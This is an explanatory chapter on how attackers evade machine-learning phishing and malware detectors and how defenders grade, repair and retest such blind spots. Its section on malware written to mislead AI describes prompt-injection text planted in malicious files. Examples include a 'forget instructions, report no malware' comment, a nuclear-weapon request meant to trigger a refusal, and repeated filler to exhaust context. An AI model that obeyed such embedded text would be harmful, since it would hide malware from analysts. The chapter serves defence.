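Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by its queries, meaning the number of inputs the attacker submits to the model. A phishing contest in August and September 2021 shows how misleading this can be. The contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detection models. They could see every model's score, and a page counted as evading a model if it scored below 0.1. The organisers ranked contestants by successful evasions and then by who had used the fewest queries. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven models, and Apruzzese and colleagues later studied the records:

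| Place | Queries | Time and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not reported |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The fourth team used 31 times as many queries as the winners but probably did less work. Apruzzese and colleagues find that the winners spent eight times as much time as the person in third place, though two people for 42 days against one for 12 is nearer seven times. Days aren't a good measure of work either. The winners deliberately waited to see what others did, and they gave up a plan to imitate the models because it would have taken too many queries. Nobody recorded the hours that any team worked.

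For a defender, the small query counts matter more than the ranking. A limit of 1,000 queries per person would have hindered only the fourth team. However, most phishers don't see a score after each attempt. If the teams had received only a yes or no, or no response at all, they would probably have needed more attempts.

The effort an attacker needs also depends heavily on the model. Košťál and Jureček ran several automatic tools that alter malware to avoid detection, mainly against EMBER, a classifier trained on files from 2018. In one collection of malware, the tools produced versions that EMBER missed for 98.4% of the 18,750 files it had originally caught. In a second collection, they succeeded with 92.2% of 25,204 files. The tools had relatively little success against the newer EMBER2024 classifier. Most of the ten leading antivirus products tested also resisted well, although a few did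 not. Košťál and Jureček concluded that none of their tools could get past advanced classifiers in a reasonable time without making the files unreasonably large.

They didn't check whether the altered files still ran, so some of the successes may be broken programs that no attacker could use. EMBER was also a weak target, catching only 42.1% of the first collection before any files were altered, whereas EMBER2024 caught 97.6%. The result is good evidence that you can't infer much about a current product from an attack on an old public model, but it doesn't show that current products are safe. MalwareTotal, one of the tools, had reportedly got 93% and 99% of files past two commercial products in its developers' own tests, while an older tool got only 17% and 15% past them. A product that stops most files altered by one tool can therefore still miss most of those altered by a better one.

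Automation is reducing the work that each attempt takes. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that attackers used AI agents to develop malware and test it against EDR, software that watches individual computers for attacks. Their tool had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. This shows that attempts now take some attackers mostly computing time, but it doesn't show how many of the techniques worked. In a 2022 remark quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without an obvious common mark. A language model can write a different conversation for every fake invoice, so that part takes little effort in the invented case.

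Whether a feature is worth its cost comes down to a comparison. Suppose an attacker sends $n$ mails. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a mail gets through without the feature and $p_1$ the chance with it. Let $q$ be the chance that a delivered mail leads to a payment, and $V$ the size of the payment. If finding the feature costs $F$ once and adding it costs $c$ per mail, it pays for itself when

$$n\,q\,V\,(p_1 - p_0) > F + n\,c.$$

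If a successful fake invoice brings in $20,000 and one delivered mail in 500 succeeds (both figures are invented), each delivered mail is worth $40 on average. In the carry-over test, a conversation raised the miss rate by 27 points, so it adds 27% of $40, or $10.80, to the average value of each mail sent. A phisher could spend almost $10.80 on writing each conversation and still profit from adding it.

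Discovery could cost more. At $300 a day, the contest winners' 84 person-days would cost $25,200, which the phisher would recover after about 2,300 mails. The invented company receives roughly that many phishing mails with a conversation in a year from all senders. The research might not be worthwhile for a phisher who attacked only this company, but it would be for one who attacked hundreds of companies with similar filters. For someone who copies the trick, $F$ is close to zero.

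The formula leaves out what happens after a failed attempt. If the filter blocks a sender whenever it catches a mail, $c$ has to include the cost of new domains. It also leaves out any effect the conversation has on the victim's behaviour. If the conversation makes the invoice more convincing, $q$ rises and the phisher gains more than $10.80.

### Malware written to mislead AI

Analysts increasingly ask language models whether suspicious files are malicious, and some malware now contains text addressed to those models. Adding the text takes almost no effort and doesn't affect how the malware runs, so it is a good test of what attackers will try when attempts are this easy. Published reports describe many more attempts than demonstrated successes.

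Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt that failed. In June 2025, somebody uploaded a half-finished program to VirusTotal, the file-scanning service. The program contained text telling any AI that read it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis.

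*GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET on 10 September 2026, describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET thinks the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. The comment is evidence of the group's intent, but it doesn't show that any scanner stopped. ESET also mentions a malicious software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can read.

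The best figures on how often such text works come from Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traced it through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the most effective techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter published the same day, gives 35% as the figure for the techniques in general. If Fetterman's longer report is right that the figure applies only to the most effective techniques, the average for all of them must be lower.

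A text that succeeds in a third of runs might always fool one model in three, or it might fool every model a third of the time. In the first case, the attacker needs a victim who uses one of the models it fools, and resending the file to anyone else achieves nothing. In the second, every victim is vulnerable to repeated attempts. A team can find out which case applies by running its own model repeatedly on the same sample.

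Fetterman also shows that attackers don't need to discover a trick themselves once it is public. One of the earliest families contained a comment telling AI tools that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors, who may not have known whether it worked. But the comment must stay readable to mislead a model, so defenders can search for it, and an attacker who adds it risks drawing attention to a file that might otherwise have passed.

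### The other layers

An attacker gains little from a blind spot in the model if another layer reliably catches the same attacks. The phishers who blurred and cropped logos evaded the model that compares pages by appearance. But MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that other components of the same system identified the phishing sites.

The chance that an attack gets through everything is

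$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(\text{model misses}) \times P(\text{others miss} \mid \text{model misses}).$$

The last term is the other layers' miss rate on attacks that the model has already missed. It is easy to get wrong because this rate is often higher than their miss rate on attacks in general, as with the evasive files in EMBER2024.

To measure it, the company sends emails from the carry-over test through a complete copy of its mail system. It sends them from newly registered domains, as a phisher might, because the other layers would treat a trusted internal account differently.

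| Version of the 200 mails (invented figures) | Missed by the model | Reached an inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 (2.0%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| With a quoted business conversation | 58 (29.0%) | 35 (17.5%) |

The other layers missed 35 of the 58 mails, or 60%. If they miss only 20% of phishing overall, a team that multiplied 29% by 20% would have expected 5.8% of the mails to arrive, a third of the actual 17.5%. At the actual rate, the conversation adds $6.60 to the value of each mail sent instead of $10.80, still far more than it costs to write one.

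Payment procedures are also a layer, although they act after delivery. The company's accounts department phones a supplier about new bank details only when the invoice exceeds $25,000, and the fake invoice was for less.

### Grading the answers

The team can grade these answers by attack potential, the biometric testers' term for an attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020), usually called ISO/IEC 19989-3, uses attack potential to evaluate the security of products that detect biometric fakes, such as fake fingerprints and faces. It separates routine tests, which have minimum sizes and maximum error rates, from a vulnerability assessment. There, evaluators try variations of the fakes, then rate the weaknesses they find and the product's resistance. An annex gives example calculations of attack potential. The standard doesn't cover mail filters,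 so a mail team can borrow the four headings but not the ratings.

It helps to grade the discovery of a weakness separately from its use, because the two can demand very different attackers. The Cylance researchers needed expert skill to work out which strings the model favoured, but anyone can append strings to a file. For the quoted conversation, the grades might look like this:

| | To discover it by experiment | To use it once known |
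|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether test mails arrived, which the phisher can learn only in part | A few employees' names |
| Skill | Moderate, to vary one feature at a time | Ordinary writing |
| Resources | Weeks of work and a supply of sending domains | One domain and a language model |
| Motivation | Enough to work for weeks without a payment | The hope of a $20,000 payment |

The right-hand column should decide the verdict unless the team has good reason to think the weakness will stay secret. Criminals can also buy tools that do the difficult work for them. MITRE ATLAS includes a case in which a fraudster bought a tool called ProKYC, used it to make a fake identity document and video, and passed a financial company's face check. A grade can therefore become out of date when a tool goes on sale, even if neither the model nor the attack has changed.

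Motivation is the hardest factor to grade because it depends on the attacker, not the weakness. Someone hoping for a single large payment will tolerate many more failures than an ordinary spammer. The team can at least estimate the attacker's potential gain from its records of the amounts sought in past frauds.

### From test results to a verdict

The results now support one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Test results that support it | What an attacker can do |
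|---|---|---|
| A fault outside the model | The model flagged the input, received only part of it or gave no verdict, or an allow-list exempted it | Repeat the attack, or sometimes any attack, wherever the same fault applies |
| A chance miss open to retries | The model catches the unchanged input on some scorings, and no feature of it hides other attacks | Resend it until one copy gets through |
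| A miss tied to one input | The model misses the input every time but catches close variants, and no feature of it hides other attacks | Resend the input exactly as it is until somebody blocks it |
| A blind spot the attacker cannot readily control | The kind has a high miss rate on fresh data, but its feature is too costly, spoils the attack, or leads to mails that other layers stop | Look for cases in which the feature occurs anyway |
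| An exploitable blind spot | The feature hides other attacks, an outsider can add it, the attacks still work, and enough pass every layer to repay the cost | Produce new attacks that use it |

More than one verdict can apply, for instance when an allow-list entry lets in a mail that the model would also have missed. If the model misses every variant of one template, but adding the template's features to other mails doesn't hide them, the team can treat the whole template as one input. When only the other layers keep attackers from using a blind spot, weakening one of those layers makes it exploitable, so the team should record which layer the verdict depends on.

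The team should leave the verdict open if it lacks the original input, repeat runs of that input unchanged, tests on altered emails from several campaigns with varied added text, or confirmation on fresh data. If nobody has sent the altered attacks through the whole system, the team may have shown that a blind spot exists but not that an attacker can exploit it. Until the team has the missing evidence, it should act on the most serious verdict the evidence still allows.

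The team doesn't need proof that an attacker has used the weakness on purpose, and waiting for that proof gives attackers time to find the weakness.

There is enough evidence to call the fake invoice miss an exploitable blind spot. The first checks placed the fault in the model, and the fifty repeat scorings ruled out a chance miss that an attacker would need retries to reproduce. The carry-over test and the next month's mail showed that the miss isn't tied to one input. An employee with no inside knowledge produced the feature in an afternoon, and 17.5% of the altered mails reached an inbox. The company still doesn't know whether the phishers in the 19 campaigns added conversations to fool the filter or the reader, but the verdict would be the same either way.

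The filter missed the other phishing mail from that week in three of fifty scorings. This looks like a chance miss, though an attacker could exploit it by retrying. But the team has never tried the mail's features on other attacks, so it can't yet be sure the miss was chance.

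## Repair the weakness and test whether it was wider than it looked

The company has concluded that phishers could use the quoted conversation at will, so it has to repair the filter. The repair is also a further test of the diagnosis. If the company blocks the fake invoice and close variants still get through, the miss was not one-off. If it trains the filter to catch phishing with a quoted conversation, and forged meeting minutes then work just as well, it drew the blind spot too narrowly. Three repairs differ in what they can show:

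| Repair | What a later miss shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Block the missed sample | If a close variant escapes, the miss was not one-off | Which feature hides the attack |
| Retrain on the whole kind of attack | If a similar attack escapes, the team drew the kind too narrowly | How the model treats manipulations absent from its training data |
| Change the model so that added content cannot lower the score | If an attack with added content escapes, it would have escaped without the addition too | Whether removing or rewording something hides an attack |

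### Blocking the sample

Blocking the exact email doesn't change the detection model. A team that skipped the earlier tests can still learn something about the model by sending it a few variants that the block doesn't match, such as the same email with a different amount or supplier.

Research on software flaws shows how often a repair built around one example falls short. In *P2Patch* (2026), AI agents patched programs, starting from a single input that triggered the flaw. An agent then attacked the accepted patches and found at least one way around the patch in 41 of 101 runs. (The researchers told the agent to look for different attacks but had no automatic check for this, so some of its finds may be old attacks in a new form.) *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that after a repair had stopped the original attack, at least one other tested attack still worked in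 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. Blocking a single mail is a weaker repair than these because it leaves the detection model unchanged.

### Retraining on the whole kind of attack

To retrain on a whole kind of attack, the team adds many varied examples of it to the training data with the correct label. If the examples come from a program that attacks the model, the method is called adversarial training. In formal terms, it looks for

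$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\bigl(f_\phi(x'),\, y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable settings, $L$ is the penalty for a wrong score, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of input $x$ that the defender considers. The inner step finds the version with the highest penalty, and the outer step adjusts $\phi$ to reduce that penalty. The defender's choice of $\Delta(x)$ is an assumption about how far the blind spot extends.

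In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how much that choice matters. Their program, also called REPLICANT, learns by trial and error to disguise Android malware with code fragments from harmless apps. They used it to harden seven detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new copy of REPLICANT against the current detector and added the disguised malware it produced to the detector's training data. For comparison, they hardened the same types of detector with APG, an older attack that always adds the fragment that lowers the detector's score most. Both attacks used the same fragments and had access to the detectors' scores.

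| Detectors hardened with | Malware that REPLICANT got past them | Malware that APG got past them |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

A team that hardened and retested its detectors with APG would have seen attacks succeed 35.6% of the time, but another attacker using the same fragments could reach 62.4%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to APG's repeated use of a small set of fragments. Individual detectors can also do worse than the averages suggest. One detector hardened with REPLICANT still missed 51.2% of the malware that APG had disguised. Hardening with REPLICANT also lowered the average F1 on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

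The researchers then repeated the hardening with only half of the fragments. REPLICANT got 8.7% of malware past the hardened detectors when it could use only that half, and 91.3% when it could use all of them. Although the other fragments were also harmless code added to malware, what the detectors had learned from the first half hardly carried over to them. A mail filter trained only on forged conversations between managers might likewise learn little about forged conversations with a supplier.

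The company therefore has a language model write conversations of many kinds and adds them to a fifth of the 100,000 phishing mails in its training data (all the company's figures are again invented). A fifth of the legitimate mails also contain a conversation, so the presence of one no longer predicts whether a mail is phishing. The company keeps all the genuine conversations, because removing most of them caused too many false alarms.

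Later updates can weaken a repair. When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors every month with newly labelled apps, the success rate of an unchanged attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly disguised malware to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, and F1 was almost as high as with ordinary updates. The company should keep adding new forged conversations whenever it retrains.

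### A score that added text cannot lower

A monotone model is built so that adding something to an input can never lower its malice score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built one for Android malware, called MalSets. It treats an app as a set of features, such as the permissions it requests, and works in three steps:

1. A text encoder and a small network turn each feature into 200 numbers.
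2. For each of the 200 positions, the model keeps only the highest number that any feature produced. This is called max pooling.
3. It multiplies these 200 highest numbers by weights that cannot be negative, and adds them up.

For an app with feature set $S$, the score before its conversion to a probability is

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where $\phi_j(s)$ is the number that feature $s$ produces in position $j$, and $b$ is a constant. If an attacker adds a set of features $o$, each maximum either rises or stays the same, so

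$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S).$$

An ordinary network adds up positive and negative contributions, so harmless features can cancel out suspicious ones. Suppose a payment request adds 3 to the score and ten ordinary sentences each subtract 0.4. The sum falls from 3 to −1, but the largest single contribution is still 3.

Herzog and colleagues attacked MalSets in five ways, adding up to 100 code fragments to each malicious app. No malware that MalSets had originally detected escaped detection, even when the attacker knew the whole model. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the formula correctly. Without the constraint on the weights, the strongest attack got 96.5% of the malware past the same design. The attack succeeded every time against an ordinary network with only its last layer constrained, because the earlier layers could still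 subtract.

The guarantee substantially reduces detection performance. The constraint lowered the F1 of the researchers' design from 48.1 to 38.4, a loss of 20.2%, and three other detectors lost between 22.8% and 64.9%. Performance falls because evidence that a mail is harmless can no longer lower its score. If a genuine mail contains everything suspicious in a phishing mail plus a long, real conversation, a monotone filter can't give it a lower score than the phishing mail. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) called the performance lost by its own early monotone detector the "cost of security".

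Whether the loss in performance is worth accepting depends on how many attackers use the manipulation. Herzog and colleagues also tested an attacker who disguised every malicious app, with the disguised apps included in the monthly retraining. The unconstrained version's F1 then fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker kept going until the detector's confidence was high enough that the app wasn't sent for human labeling. MalSets stayed at 38.4. Only about 2% of the phishing at the invented company contains a conversation, so replacing the whole filter with a monotone one would probably lose more than it gained.

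A monotone model can also run alongside other classifiers, as Microsoft described doing in its Defender product in 2019. Its example was LockerGoga, ransomware with one variant that carried a digital signature backed by a trusted authority. A model might count that signature as evidence of legitimate software, but the monotone models ignored signatures and other signs of harmlessness.

For mail, the guarantee has some gaps. It holds only if an addition leaves all the original features in place. This condition fails if the filter cuts off long mails and the conversation pushes the invoice past the cutoff. It also fails if the filter processes the mail as one continuous text, because the added words change how it handles the rest. Earlier spam research split each mail into segments, but Herzog and colleagues point out that words added to a segment can still lower that segment's score. A phisher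 could, for example, put the managers' approval in the same paragraph as the payment request. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who remove suspicious features or tamper with the training data. BlackBerry's repair of Cylance was similar but weaker, since it removed only the features that were easiest to manipulate.

### How many weaknesses there were

A search for groups of similar errors can produce a long list, and repairing one group helps show how many separate weaknesses the list contains. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) studied a model that classifies photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. The model got only half of the white, sitting teddy bears right. They trained it further on 20 new pictures of white, sitting teddy bears and measured its accuracy again.

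| Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Other error groups that share one of these features | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error groups that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that error groups are not distinct bugs. Their search listed 1,086 groups for this model, but the number of separate causes may be far smaller. The evidence for this is thin because they repaired only one group, the related groups gained only 2.2 points, and they didn't compare the repaired model with one trained on 20 ordinary pictures. The extra teddy bears might simply have made the model more likely to answer "teddy bear", which would help some groups and hurt others.

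Even so, the method is easy to copy. After the repair, the company measures the miss rate again for every kind of phishing on its list. If the filter also catches more phishing with long legal footers, the two weaknesses probably have a common cause, such as giving too much weight to ordinary business text as a sign that an email is safe. If the filter catches fewer emails of some other kind, the repair has weakened it there.

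### The retest

The retest needs attacks that were not used in the repair. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) describes a careful way to build them from Windows scripts. The researchers took malicious scripts that the model caught, changed one suspicious detail in each, and kept only the variants that were still valid and did the same harm. A comparison of the model before and after a repair should start from attacks that both versions catch.

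The company takes 150 phishing emails from campaigns absent from the training data. Employees write a new conversation for each, because the language model that wrote the training examples might repeat the same patterns. The old version of the filter misses 42 of the 150, so the variants are good enough to expose the weakness. The repaired version misses none. By the rule of three, its miss rate for such emails is probably below about 2%, which is roughly the filter's miss rate for phishing in general. To show a rate below 0.5%, the company would need about 600 variants.

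That limit applies only to variants like the 150. A real attacker would respond to the repair, so whoever tests the repair has to be free to respond too. The monthly-update test in REPLICANT used attacks that didn't change, and these got only 0.1% of malware past the hardened detectors before the updates began. In the main test, an attacker with full access to the hardened detectors got 9.9% past them. The tests also covered different periods, which may explain part of the gap. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, the attacker kept working after each repair and won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. These rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials.

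The tester's successes count only if the attacks still work. Biswas found that an automatic rewriter could raise a prompt-injection detector's miss rate to nearly 100%, but the rewriter turned only about one injection in six into a working attack that the detector missed.

The employee who played the attacker earlier now gets two days with the repaired filter and sees its verdict on every attempt. She can replace the conversation with meeting minutes, or write the payment request into the conversation itself. If one of these tricks works on several emails, the company has to widen its description of the blind spot, extend the training data and retest with a new set of variants.

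A filter that flagged every mail with a conversation would also have passed the test on the 150, so the company must also check legitimate mail. This needs a much larger sample, because even a tiny increase in the rate of false alarms affects many people. The company scores 100,000 genuine conversations from its archive. The old version flags 40 and the repaired one 90. At about 200,000 such mails a month, the repair adds roughly 100 false alarms a month, or about two for each phishing mail it stops. The company accepts this increase. It also scores the 1,947 genuine mails whose conversations had no match in the archive, since these look most like forgeries. The old version flagged none of them, and the repaired one flags six.

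Finally, the company runs all its saved attacks through the new version, because an update can miss attacks that the old version caught. Ghiani and colleagues roughly halved such misses in Android malware detectors by adding a training penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on examples the old model had got right. A team using this method for a repair should keep the penalty small on examples the old model got wrong, because otherwise it will push the new model to repeat the mistakes the repair is meant to correct.

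### Earlier attacks in the logs

Phishers may have used conversations long before anyone noticed the fake invoice. Two employees read every mail with an unmatched conversation from a single month, and doing the same for a full year would take them about twelve weeks. The company therefore runs the old mails through the repaired filter first. The employees then read everything it flags, plus a random sample of the rest in case the filter still misses some attacks.

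For each phishing mail they find, they check whether anyone replied or paid. They also search all other mail and payment records for the same bank details and sender domains, which can reveal attacks that had no quoted conversation. If the adaptive tester has found another kind of text that works, they search for that too. The search only goes back as far as the company has kept its mail, so finding nothing doesn't rule out older attacks.
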